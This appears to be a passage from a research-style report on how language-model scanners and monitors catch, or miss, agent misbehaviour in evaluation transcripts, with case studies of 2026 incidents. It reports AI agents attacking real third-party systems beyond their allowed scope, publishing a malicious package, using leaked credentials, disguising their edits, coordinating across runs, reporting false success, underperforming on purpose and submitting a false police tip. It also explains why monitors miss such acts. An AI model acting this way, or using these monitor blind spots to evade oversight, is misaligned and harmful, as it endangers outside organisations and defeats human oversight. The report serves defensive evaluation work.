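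A second model that reviews only flagged cases can lower recall but can't raise it, so the true rates may well be higher. The researchers also found that omissions, such as a skipped mandatory review, were harder to detect than actions because the scanner had to check the entire transcript. But one user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, so the rate might be quite different among other users.

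### Why the results differ so much

Comparing precision across these studies is misleading because true cases were much more common in some than in others. Half of the τ-Bench tasks were flawed, so a scanner that flagged every task would have had 50% precision. The next table shows what each scanner's precision would be if true cases made up only 1% of the total, assuming its recall and rate of false alarms stayed the same.

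| Scanner | Recall | Benign cases flagged | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, best model (METR) | 87% | 5% | 15% |
| Sandbagging, best model (METR) | 78% | 5% | 14% |
| Leaked answers, Sonnet 4.6 (Mohl and colleagues) | 42% | 5% | 8% |
| Guessable answers, GPT-5.4 (Mohl and colleagues) | 93% | 14% | 6% |
| Leaked answers, GPT-5.4 (Mohl and colleagues) | 70% | 16% | 4% |
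| Flawed tasks, Sonnet 4.5 (Kirgis and colleagues) | 96% | 36% | 3% |
| Tool failures, Sonnet 4.6 (Mohl and colleagues) | 17% | 8% | 2% |

If one task in a hundred were bad, the τ-Bench scanner's precision would drop from 73% to 3%, because it flagged more than a third of the sound tasks. Those false alarms were manageable with 50 tasks, since people could check every one, but they would make the scanner useless for finding such rare cases. At the same rate, even the best scanner in the table would raise nearly six false alarms for each true case.

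How researchers collected their test cases probably explains much of the variation in recall. In Mohl and colleagues' study, weighting the misses cut GPT-5.4's recall for ambiguous formats from 70% to 25%. Kirgis and colleagues checked every task, so their figures did not need weighting. METR measured recall only on cases it had found or created.

The behaviours also differ in how much of the evidence is in the transcript. An agent that refuses usually says so, and one that tampers with a clock leaves the code there. But whether a missing package is a flaw depends on what the benchmark's designer intended, which may not be in the transcript.

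Extra information can partly make up for this. The τ-Bench scanners had the policy and the answer key, and their recall was high. Mohl and colleagues also describe another team's automated auditor, BenchGuard, which looks for faults in scientific benchmarks. On one benchmark, giving it full agent transcripts raised one model's recall from 83.3% to 91.7%. Results were inconsistent on a second benchmark, where only transcript summaries were available.

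Newer models may do better than any of these figures, since Mohl and colleagues used mid-tier models and neither they nor METR tried hard to optimise their scanners. But newer scanners will usually read transcripts from newer agents, whose misbehaviour may be harder to recognise, so evaluators can't assume that recall will improve.

### Does this only move the problem up a level?

Kirgis and colleagues discuss an objection to using language models to scan transcripts. Evaluators turn to transcripts because benchmark scores are unreliable, but a language model applying a complicated rubric can be unreliable in the same ways. Somebody has to evaluate the scanner, and if they use another model for that, somebody has to evaluate that model too. Having a leading model read million-token transcripts several times is also expensive, and an evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more by running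 more attempts or adding more tasks.

They reply that scanners only have to provide useful evidence at a reasonable cost. They argue that a model that is a poor agent can still be a good grader, because looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps.

The results support the idea that grading is easier than acting, but only for some behaviours. The Cybench scanner recognised refusals almost perfectly. GPT-5.4 found 93% of the guessable answers, but Sonnet 4.6 missed more than half of them. Sonnet 4.6 also did little better than chance on tool failures, although the task required only reading. Grading is probably easier than acting when the evidence is in the text and the rubric is clear, but much less so when the grader has to work out what a benchmark's designer intended.

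Checking a scanner ultimately relies on people reading a sample of transcripts and deciding for themselves, but two careful teams disagreed about 18% of the τ-Bench tasks. No scanner could have matched both teams' labels perfectly, and a measured precision of 73% may depend as much on the labels as on the scanner.

People also have to repeat this work for new benchmarks, because results can transfer badly, as they did when GPT-5.4 had trouble with customer-service conversations and Sonnet 4.6 fell from 98% to 44%. At twenty minutes each, the 742 reviews behind Mohl and colleagues' test would take about 250 hours, and they still left wide intervals. Evaluators can't spend that long on every new benchmark and behaviour, so they will often use scanners whose recall they have measured only roughly or in a different setting.

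Kirgis and colleagues have the better argument on computing costs. An agent's model normally has to process the whole record again at every step, whereas a scanner can read the finished transcript once. If an agent takes 100 steps of equal length, a single reading of the transcript processes about 2% as much text as the agent's model did. The saving in money is smaller, because discounts for repeated text make the agent's rereading cheaper. A scanner run with ten separate questions may also have to read the whole transcript ten times.

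Kapoor and colleagues' attempts cost an average of $1.84 each. At the prices Apollo Research reported for its coding transcripts, scanning all 21,730 attempts would cost about $870 with a cheap model, or 2% of what the attempts themselves cost. Apollo's panel of three leading models would cost about $19,300, or nearly half. These comparisons are rough because the transcripts differ in length, but scanning everything with the best models would clearly be expensive.

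Whether that money would be better spent on more attempts depends on the benchmark. On τ-Bench Airline, more attempts would have produced a more precise estimate of a score that was about half what it should have been, because an agent can't reliably pass a task with a wrong answer key. On SWE-bench Verified, the successful cheating that CAISI found changed o4-mini's score by only about one percentage point, so an evaluator who cares only about the score might do better to buy more attempts or more tasks. Reading a few dozen transcripts by hand costs little and gives the evaluator some idea of which situation applies before committing the money.

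## Why scanners miss some kinds of transcript

A scanner with 80% recall misses one true case in five, but those misses are rarely random. Suppose 100 agents cheat, 80 of them openly and 20 in a way that leaves only faint traces. A scanner that flags 76 of the open cases and 4 of the faint ones has 80% recall overall but only 20% on the faint cases. An evaluator who finds no cheating and uses the overall recall to calculate an upper limit will set it four times too low for the faint kind. Scanning more runs doesn't help much. If each run had an independent 80% chance of being flagged, an agent that cheated in ten runs would go unnoticed about once in ten million times, but a scanner that can't detect the method could miss all ten.

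Published tests show that monitors miss some types of misbehaviour more than others. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared language models as monitors for several types. With every prompt tested, the models missed many cases of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. For specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the letter of a task but not its purpose, miss rates were moderate and varied a lot between models.

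How often a scanner misses failures also depends on which agent produced the transcript. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared 15 automated judges with expert labels on runs by four web agents. One judge accepted 4.7% of one agent's failed runs and 17.9% of another's. All 15 accepted failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful agent, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. Across eight versions of a coding agent, judges also tended to accept failed patches more often from the more successful versions (average rank correlation 0.94), though the labels for those patches came from software tests, which are sometimes wrong. Still, evaluators mostly scan new and capable models, so recall measured on weaker models will probably be too high.

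### The agent's own account

Anthropic tested its monitors on the security incidents of 2026. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a hacking exercise while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's offline monitor, whose first stage is a prompted Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. When staff removed the reasoning and left only the user turns, tool calls and tool results, the flag rate rose to about 50%.

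Whether those actions were harmful depended on whether the systems were real. The tool results contained considerable evidence that they were, but in its reasoning the model kept interpreting that evidence innocently. Separate copies of Mythos 5 shown each tool result in isolation were much more likely to interpret it as a sign of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run, so the evidence wasn't especially hard to read. People can make the same mistake as the monitor. In its first report, Anthropic largely accepted what the model said it believed, and it now says it should have been more careful.

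In a different incident, an internal research model also broke into a real third party's system. The monitor flagged that run only because the model's reasoning eventually described the harm. It found nothing to flag in the tool calls or results, so it would have missed the incident if the reasoning had been removed from every scan.

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) gives a more ordinary example. A web agent tried several times to apply a filter, failed, and then reported that it had succeeded. The judge, GPT-4o, repeated the claim in its reasoning and passed the run.

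But an agent's claims don't always have this effect. Li randomly varied whether three judges saw a coding agent's final message along with its patch, and found no increase, on average, in how often they accepted failed patches. The judges could check the patch directly, which may explain the result. A final message is also much shorter than reasoning that explains away the evidence throughout a long run.

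An evaluator can test for this problem by scanning the same transcripts with and without the reasoning, then reading the ones where the verdicts differ. Accepting a flag from either scan would have caught both of Anthropic's incidents. Running both scans can nearly double the cost, and accepting either flag will add false alarms. The 50% figure comes from a real attack, so it doesn't show how many harmless exercises the second scan would flag. Anthropic also recommends testing monitors against misleading reasoning, and has added a classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

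### Facts outside the transcript

Some transcripts look innocent unless the reader knows more about the task. In one run that METR collected, an agent had to train a model to 90% accuracy. It reported that it had tried many approaches but kept running into time limits and could not reach the target. The agent had used only 50.2% of its tokens, and both people and other models had completed the task. Giving up early doesn't prove that the agent was deliberately underperforming, but without those two facts the run looks like an honest failure, and a scanner would have little reason to flag it.

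General instructions can also give a scanner the wrong context. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a classifier to check actions before they happen. Anthropic found that the classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's. The research model's run looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise, and the classifier had instructions not to block intended parts of such exercises. The task prompt didn't specify which systems were in scope, so the transcript alone could not show whether the agent had permission to attack them.

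A judge may also apply a standard that the benchmark doesn't use. Li found a judge that reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's grading ignored.

Errors of this kind tend to depend on the task. The two scanner models that Mohl and colleagues used disagreed in consistent ways within particular benchmarks. Evaluators should therefore break down flags and audit results by benchmark, and look closely at any benchmark where the scanner flags almost everything or almost nothing. CAISI attached the intended solution to its transcripts, and evaluators can also add which systems the agent is allowed to touch and how other agents did on the task. Somebody has to write this information down, and they may find that the benchmark's designers never decided what was allowed.

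### Evidence in several places

In one run on SWE-bench Verified, an agent opened a later fix from the version history at message 69 and wrote an identical patch at message 86. Mohl and colleagues' scanner caught this because it could compare the two messages, including a comment the agent had copied. If software had split the transcript between those messages and scanned each piece separately, one piece would have contained a search through the version history and the other a normal-looking patch.

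Overlapping the pieces helps keep nearby messages together. If each piece has 100 messages and shares 20 with the next, any two messages fewer than 20 apart will appear together in at least one piece. This adds about 25% to the text the scanner reads. Overlap won't connect events hundreds of messages apart. For those, a model can extract facts from each piece, such as which files the agent opened and where its code came from, and a second call can look for connections between them.

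An evaluator can measure how much a scanner misses in the middle of long transcripts by planting the same event near the start, middle or end of otherwise similar transcripts and comparing recall at each position.

When an agent delegates work to sub-agents, the evidence is spread across separate logs. Suppose one sub-agent downloads a published solution and saves it in a file called "notes", and another opens the file and writes the answer. A scanner that reads each log separately finds a download in one and a sub-agent using another's notes in the other. The evaluator has to match the file across both logs to connect the two.

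Other behaviour becomes visible only across many runs. METR expects that real sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) may look benign in any single transcript. An agent might solve hard chemistry problems but fail easy ones, and each failure could pass for an ordinary mistake. A scanner that checks one transcript at a time cannot find this pattern, so evaluators also have to compare scores across tasks.

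### Behaviour the rubric leaves out

Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had not closely tracked what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. Staff then wrote a classifier for milder forms and ran it on training episodes from five models. It flagged 1.7% to 4.1% of episodes, depending on the model and stage of training.

Anthropic also sorted the flagged episodes from Mythos 5 by type. In 42.1% of them, the model recognised a rule but decided that the tests wouldn't check it. In only 0.5% did the model dismiss the situation as unreal, as it did during its attack. A scanner that missed all episodes of that type but found all the others would still have had 99.5% recall on these episodes.

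A scanner can also miss a problem that its rubric covers because it looks for the wrong sign of it. Mohl and colleagues wanted to find tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, which is a flaw in the task whether or not any agent guesses. But their scanners were more likely to flag runs in which the agent tried to get around the task than runs in which it worked in good faith, so a flawed task could go unflagged because the agents behaved well. The guessing rubric covered both the number of plausible answers and the agent's behaviour, and the researchers noticed that the scanner handled such combined questions poorly. They recommend narrower scanners.

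No evaluator can list every relevant behaviour in advance. METR's reviewers added labels as they read, including for hard-coded answers and for agents that realised they were in a test. An "other" category can catch some unlisted behaviours, and people reading random transcripts may notice more. When evaluators add a behaviour to the rubric, they should rescan old transcripts, including those marked "nothing concerning", because the earlier scan did not check for it.

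### Evidence nobody recorded

Many logs don't contain the agent's reasoning. Only 4,426 of the 10,919 transcripts in METR's collection include it. If an agent considers whether it is being tested and then behaves normally, the only evidence may be in its reasoning, and a scanner can't find that evidence if the reasoning is missing. A shortened version may be enough for some purposes. When METR had a model condense the reasoning to at most half its length, the scanners performed about as well as before.

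Evaluators sometimes leave out the agent's actions as well. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compared a judge that received only a customer-service agent's goal and final answer with one that also received every thought, tool call and result. An agent might look up an order a second time when it should have checked the refund policy, and still write a plausible answer. The first judge could not detect this mistake. Without the missing evidence, it also guessed badly, with a false-alarm rate of 33%, even though its prompt explained that being unable to verify an answer was not evidence of a fault.

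A complete transcript can still contain too little evidence of a problem. On CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 used a program's secret key without first looking for it, apparently because it had memorised the key in training. The only clue was the missing search, which both of Mohl and colleagues' scanners detected. But the scanners and the human reviewer all gave the run a severity score of 1, which was too low for a flag. The study excluded faults in the grading software because a transcript usually doesn't show them.

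Changing the scanner's model or prompt won't recover evidence that is missing from the transcript. Evaluators can save other records, such as network traffic and the final state of the agent's machine, and should report which behaviours the scan could not have detected. To learn how much a scanner depends on one kind of record, they can remove it from transcripts of known cases and count how many of those cases the scanner still flags.

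### Mistakes that models share

A scanner may accept an agent's bad argument because it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this by measuring how much models' errors overlap. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so a standard measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

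k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here, agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agreed on 91%, k would be 0.5. The researchers' version also accounts for whether the models chose the same wrong answer and how much probability they gave it.

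The researchers then had nine models judge answers to exam questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

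These judges had to rely on their own knowledge, so the effect may be smaller when a scanner has the intended solution. The effect also doesn't explain every miss within a model family. The monitor that missed Mythos 5's attack was another Claude model, but it flagged about half of the actions once the reasoning was removed, so a shared inability to recognise them was probably not its main problem.

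A model from another company may also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, and between models that were individually more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study could not determine whether this came from similar training, overly literal reading, unclear conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

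A second scanner helps less when it tends to miss the same transcripts as the first. If two scanners each have 80% recall and a flag from either is accepted, their combined recall is 96% when their misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12% of the transcripts they should flag (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.16), and combined recall falls to 88%. Reading the transcripts on which the scanners disagree won't reveal any of that 12%, so people have to label some transcripts that neither scanner flagged.

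Changing only the judging method may also leave the same gaps. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran five methods on 931 transcripts, all with the same underlying model, and looked for "hard-core failures", transcripts that at least four of the methods judged wrongly. An evaluator with labelled transcripts could do the same to find cases where a new prompt is unlikely to be enough.

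A model is also more lenient when an action appears to be its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code patches either in a fresh conversation or right after writing them. In the fresh conversation, ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in a later turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. In one test of insecure code, the bias made approval five times as likely.

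The bias came mostly from the structure of the conversation, and telling the model that it had written the code did not cause it. Triage usually avoids the bias because the scanner reads a finished transcript in a new conversation, but asking an agent to check its own work at the end of a run does not avoid it. The bias was also much weaker on code written by other models or people, so a test that uses a fixed set of such examples can make self-checking look more reliable than it is.

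### How refining a scanner can entrench a blind spot

Evaluators often improve a scanner by reading what it flagged and rewriting the rubric to remove the false alarms. This can also remove a whole class of true cases without anyone noticing.

Suppose agents copied their answers in 100 of 10,000 coding runs, 70 times from the version history and 30 times from a newer copy of the software that they downloaded. The first scanner flags 300 runs, and staff confirm 66 true cases, 60 of which involve the version history. Staff add the confirmed cases to the rubric as examples. They also add an instruction to ignore downloads, because many of the false alarms are agents downloading packages for ordinary reasons.

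| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Version-history cases flagged, out of 70 | 60 | 66 |
| Download cases flagged, out of 30 | 6 | 0 |
| False alarms | 234 | 44 |
| Precision | 22% | 60% |
| Recall | 66% | 66% |

The revised rubric misses download cases, but the revision looks like a clear success because staff now confirm the same number of cases while reading about a third as many transcripts. If they test the rubric on the 66 cases they confirmed earlier, and it flags all 60 that involve the version history, they will measure its recall as 91%. They can't discover the gap by reading the next round of flags, because those flags will contain no download cases.

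A simple safeguard is to list the transcripts that the old version flagged and the new one doesn't. The six confirmed download cases would be on that list. It also helps to keep confirmed cases of each kind and report recall separately for each, even if the numbers are small. Neither step would reveal a kind of case that the first version missed completely, so some labelled transcripts have to come from outside the flagged set.

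Mohl and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having people label 770 development transcripts without using the scanners. This let them see what the scanners missed, and they focused on reducing misses rather than false alarms. For rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and having people label what it finds.

Even a good set of labels becomes less useful when the agent changes. Li points out that rescoring a fixed set of labelled outputs shows whether the judge has changed, but can't reveal errors the judge makes on a new agent's outputs. In a test on coding agents, Li corrected the judges' results for a new version using error rates measured on the previous one. The average error in comparing the versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

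## Searching past transcripts after the security incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching its own old transcripts for anything similar. It searched three times in seven weeks, using a different set of transcripts each time, and its account of what had happened changed during that time.

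### Three incidents in two days

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July, soon found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day they had identified three incidents. The review covered 141,006 runs. On 27 July, Anthropic notified the affected organisations, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

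All three incidents happened in exercises run with Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The agent had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a secret string. According to the prompt, the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The prompt also didn't limit where the agent could look.

| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data |
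| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious Python package that 15 real systems installed, then used one security company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after concluding that the company was real |

These six runs are about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 reviewed. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4% chance of opening at least one of the six. Each involved at least ten hours of work by the agent, so it would have taken a long time to read. Once Anthropic knew what kind of event to look for, finding the incidents took about a day.

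The earliest of these incidents had gone unnoticed since April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the likely reason. The company generally scanned only a sample of transcripts after evaluations had finished, although it monitored some high-risk evaluations, in some cases while they ran. If the sample had been one in ten, for example, an incident confined to a single run would have had a 90% chance of not being scanned.

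### The transcripts that the search overlooked

The July report described the 141,006 as runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whereas in September Anthropic described them as runs in which it *believed* Claude could have done so. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff had found another set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. They scanned the set and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. It happened about three months before the earliest incident that Anthropic had reported in July.

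Anthropic attributes the gap to its use of an "agentic search", which it chose because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In such a search, a model decides step by step where to look. This can be fast, but the model may not reach every relevant transcript.

The search missed the January run because the run was not among the 141,006 it covered, not because a scanner read it and wrongly cleared it. An audit sample drawn from that set could not have included it. Anthropic found the gap because it had to reassemble the records for a different purpose. Other evaluators could look for such gaps deliberately by having two people separately build the list of relevant runs, then investigating any run that appears on only one list.

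It is also risky to choose runs by whether staff think those runs had internet access. The incidents happened because people were wrong about which environments were sealed, and a list based on the same beliefs could leave out the environments they were wrong about. Whether or not this explains the set that Anthropic overlooked, it is a reason to check access using network records or the transcripts.

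There is a reasonable case for having searched quickly. Anthropic notified the affected organisations four days after it began searching, and they would have waited longer if it had first made sure its list was complete. In the July report, Anthropic said that the report reflected its current understanding. But it gave the number of runs without explaining how it had assembled them, and a reader could easily have taken 141,006 for the full total.

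### 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. The set included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, along with many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and sub-agent logs. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

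The search used traces of internet access in the transcripts, so it did not rely on what staff believed. This design also kept the cost manageable. At four cents per transcript, the price Apollo Research reported for a cheap model on coding transcripts, having a model read all 481 million would cost about $19 million, compared with about $370,000 for 9.2 million. The actual costs could be quite different, since the transcripts vary so much in length.

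The first stage could only catch incidents that left an address in the log. An agent that damaged something on Anthropic's own network might never have used a public address, and an incomplete log might omit one that was used. The result is therefore good evidence about attacks over the internet but much weaker evidence about other kinds of serious misbehaviour.

Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small test of the whole search. Even if they were a random sample of serious incidents, finding all four would be compatible with recall as low as 47%. They weren't a random sample, since the same partner had built all four exercises and Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it ran the search. It is still somewhat reassuring that the search found the Mythos 5 run, which Anthropic's offline monitor would have missed. The two checks must have differed in some important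 way, and my best guess is that they were designed to answer different questions.

The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic disclosed some in October. A search of Anthropic's archive could not find what its models had done in tests run by others. AISI discovered a serious incident involving Mythos 5 on 28 July, four days after Anthropic had identified its first three.

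### What the models said they believed

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. The company concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The evidence that Claude believed the systems were part of the exercise was mostly the models' own reasoning. Mythos 5, for example, wrote that publishing a package on the real internet would not be okay, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

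Staff had found the right transcript and passage, so the mistake was in interpretation. Anthropic withdrew the claim in September, after testing it in several ways.

One test measured how skewed the model's reading of the evidence had been during the attack. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown one tool result at a time, judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

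Staff also edited the evidence the model had seen and reran it from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package. Adding signs that the systems were real raised the share of reruns in which the model said they were, or might be, real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time in either case. If the model had acted because it believed the systems weren't real, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

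The belief did matter in one version of the test. When staff inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

These results make the July explanation hard to defend, but they don't show that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone. The reruns also began partway through the attack, so the model may partly have been continuing what it had already started. Language models graded most of the outputs, which staff could not check in full.

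The reruns undermined another conclusion. The July report had noted, with some caution, that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop after recognising that its target was real, which suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When staff reran that model from earlier points, it kept attacking in most cases, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Because a transcript records only one of the things a model might have done, reviewers who find an agent stopping at the right moment should rerun it a few times before giving it much credit.

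### How AISI reviewed its own incident

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the incident when it noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The activity had begun on 25 July.

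Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had run one evaluation 122 times across seven models, and it reviewed all the runs using automated scanning and manual analysis by experts, though people may not have read every transcript in full. The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

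At that rate, a random sample of ten Mythos 5 transcripts would have had a 93% chance of including at least one with an unsanctioned action. Anthropic needed a large search because its incidents were so rare, but at AISI, reading a small daily sample would probably have revealed the problem before the Tor alert did. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

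The transcripts were still essential for working out what had happened. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which might have misled anyone who looked only at the project's public page. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used what it had left. A reviewer would have to compare several runs to follow this.

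AISI was also more careful than Anthropic about what the agent believed. In its August report, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and that the evidence so far was mixed. AISI and Anthropic both then investigated further and published their results on 23 October.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

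Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The agent's belief that it was being tested is therefore not a good enough reason for a reviewer to reject a flag. The reviewer can record the agent's explanation but should judge the action separately.

AISI also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts, containing close to four million messages, by the time of the disclosure. That is far more than its staff could have read by hand, so the results would depend much more on the scanner than those of the much narrower review of the 122 runs.

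### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a group of milder cases, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits on its own web tool. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request.

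The best-documented case took place on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip the model submitted through the tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

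The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Fortune doesn't explain how Anthropic found the run, or how much of the 81 days had passed by then.

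A run like this could easily go unnoticed. At the time, Anthropic generally scanned only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. The agent was meant to have internet access, so a check for unexpected access would have found nothing wrong. According to Bot Mutiny, the agent's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. A scanner that compared the agent's actions with its instructions might therefore have passed the run. Because the spam filter worked, nobody outside the company had reason to complain.

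The September search could have missed the tip in several ways. It covered many non-cyber evaluations but may not have included this one, which would be another failure of coverage. If the run was included, the first stage would almost certainly have passed it on because it involved real web addresses. Claude might then have judged it harmless, or flagged it as a minor problem that fell below the bar for the September report. The published result, that there were no other cases of similar or worse severity, is consistent with all of these possibilities.

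That result also depends on who judges severity. Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe than the July incidents and says that they had minimal real-world impact. This seems right for the tip, but that outcome depended on a spam filter. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted police time or cast suspicion on someone. Evaluators who search for serious incidents should publish at least a count of the milder ones, so that others can decide whether they agree with the cutoff.

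A scanner built around the most common type of case might have missed the Haiku 4.5 case. According to Fortune, Anthropic describes most of the October behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Nothing had blocked Haiku 4.5, which made something up because its task was to fill in web pages. To catch this, a scanner would need a separate question, such as whether the agent had given false information to a real person or organisation.

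### METR's investigation

Anthropic chose the transcripts, designed the scan and decided what counted as serious in all three searches. It has since given METR access to check this work. Under an agreement that Anthropic announced in September, METR can examine transcripts outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR's investigation includes the January incident, which Anthropic had not studied in as much depth as the other three.

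With that access, an outside investigator could reread the seven known runs and also compare Anthropic's list of transcripts with billing or server records to look for other missing sets. It could draw its own audit sample from the transcripts the September search did not flag, and judge the milder cases by its own standard of severity.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had already investigated OpenAI's incident and published their findings in August. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report, unlike METR's, contained essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. Anthropic found that such reasoning can mislead, but outsiders can hardly dispute a company's interpretation of it without seeing the text. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, which contains nearly 1,900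 actions, so readers can check its interpretation of the most worrying case. AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR review its own incident.

### Changes to monitoring

Anthropic's main change was to stop relying on samples read after the fact. Anthropic says that by the end of August it had deployed a classifier that monitors its internal cyber evaluations as they run. If a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. This is encouraging, but the monitors' builders knew about the incidents, so the result doesn't test the monitors on unfamiliar cases.

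The company put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid rewarding a model for evading it. It also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It found no runs using its own sandbox software in which a model had broken out to reach something it shouldn't. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

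Outside organisations that test Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards must now follow new rules. Before each evaluation, they should confirm that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. Prompts should state what is in scope and give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. A monitor should be given the scope of the exercise and follow the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic.

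Telling the monitor what is in scope is probably more important than telling the agent. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder of what was in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. Those reruns began in the middle of an attack, so an instruction given at the start might work better. But an agent that works for thirty hours will be far from its first instructions by the end, whereas a monitor can be given the scope again with every check.

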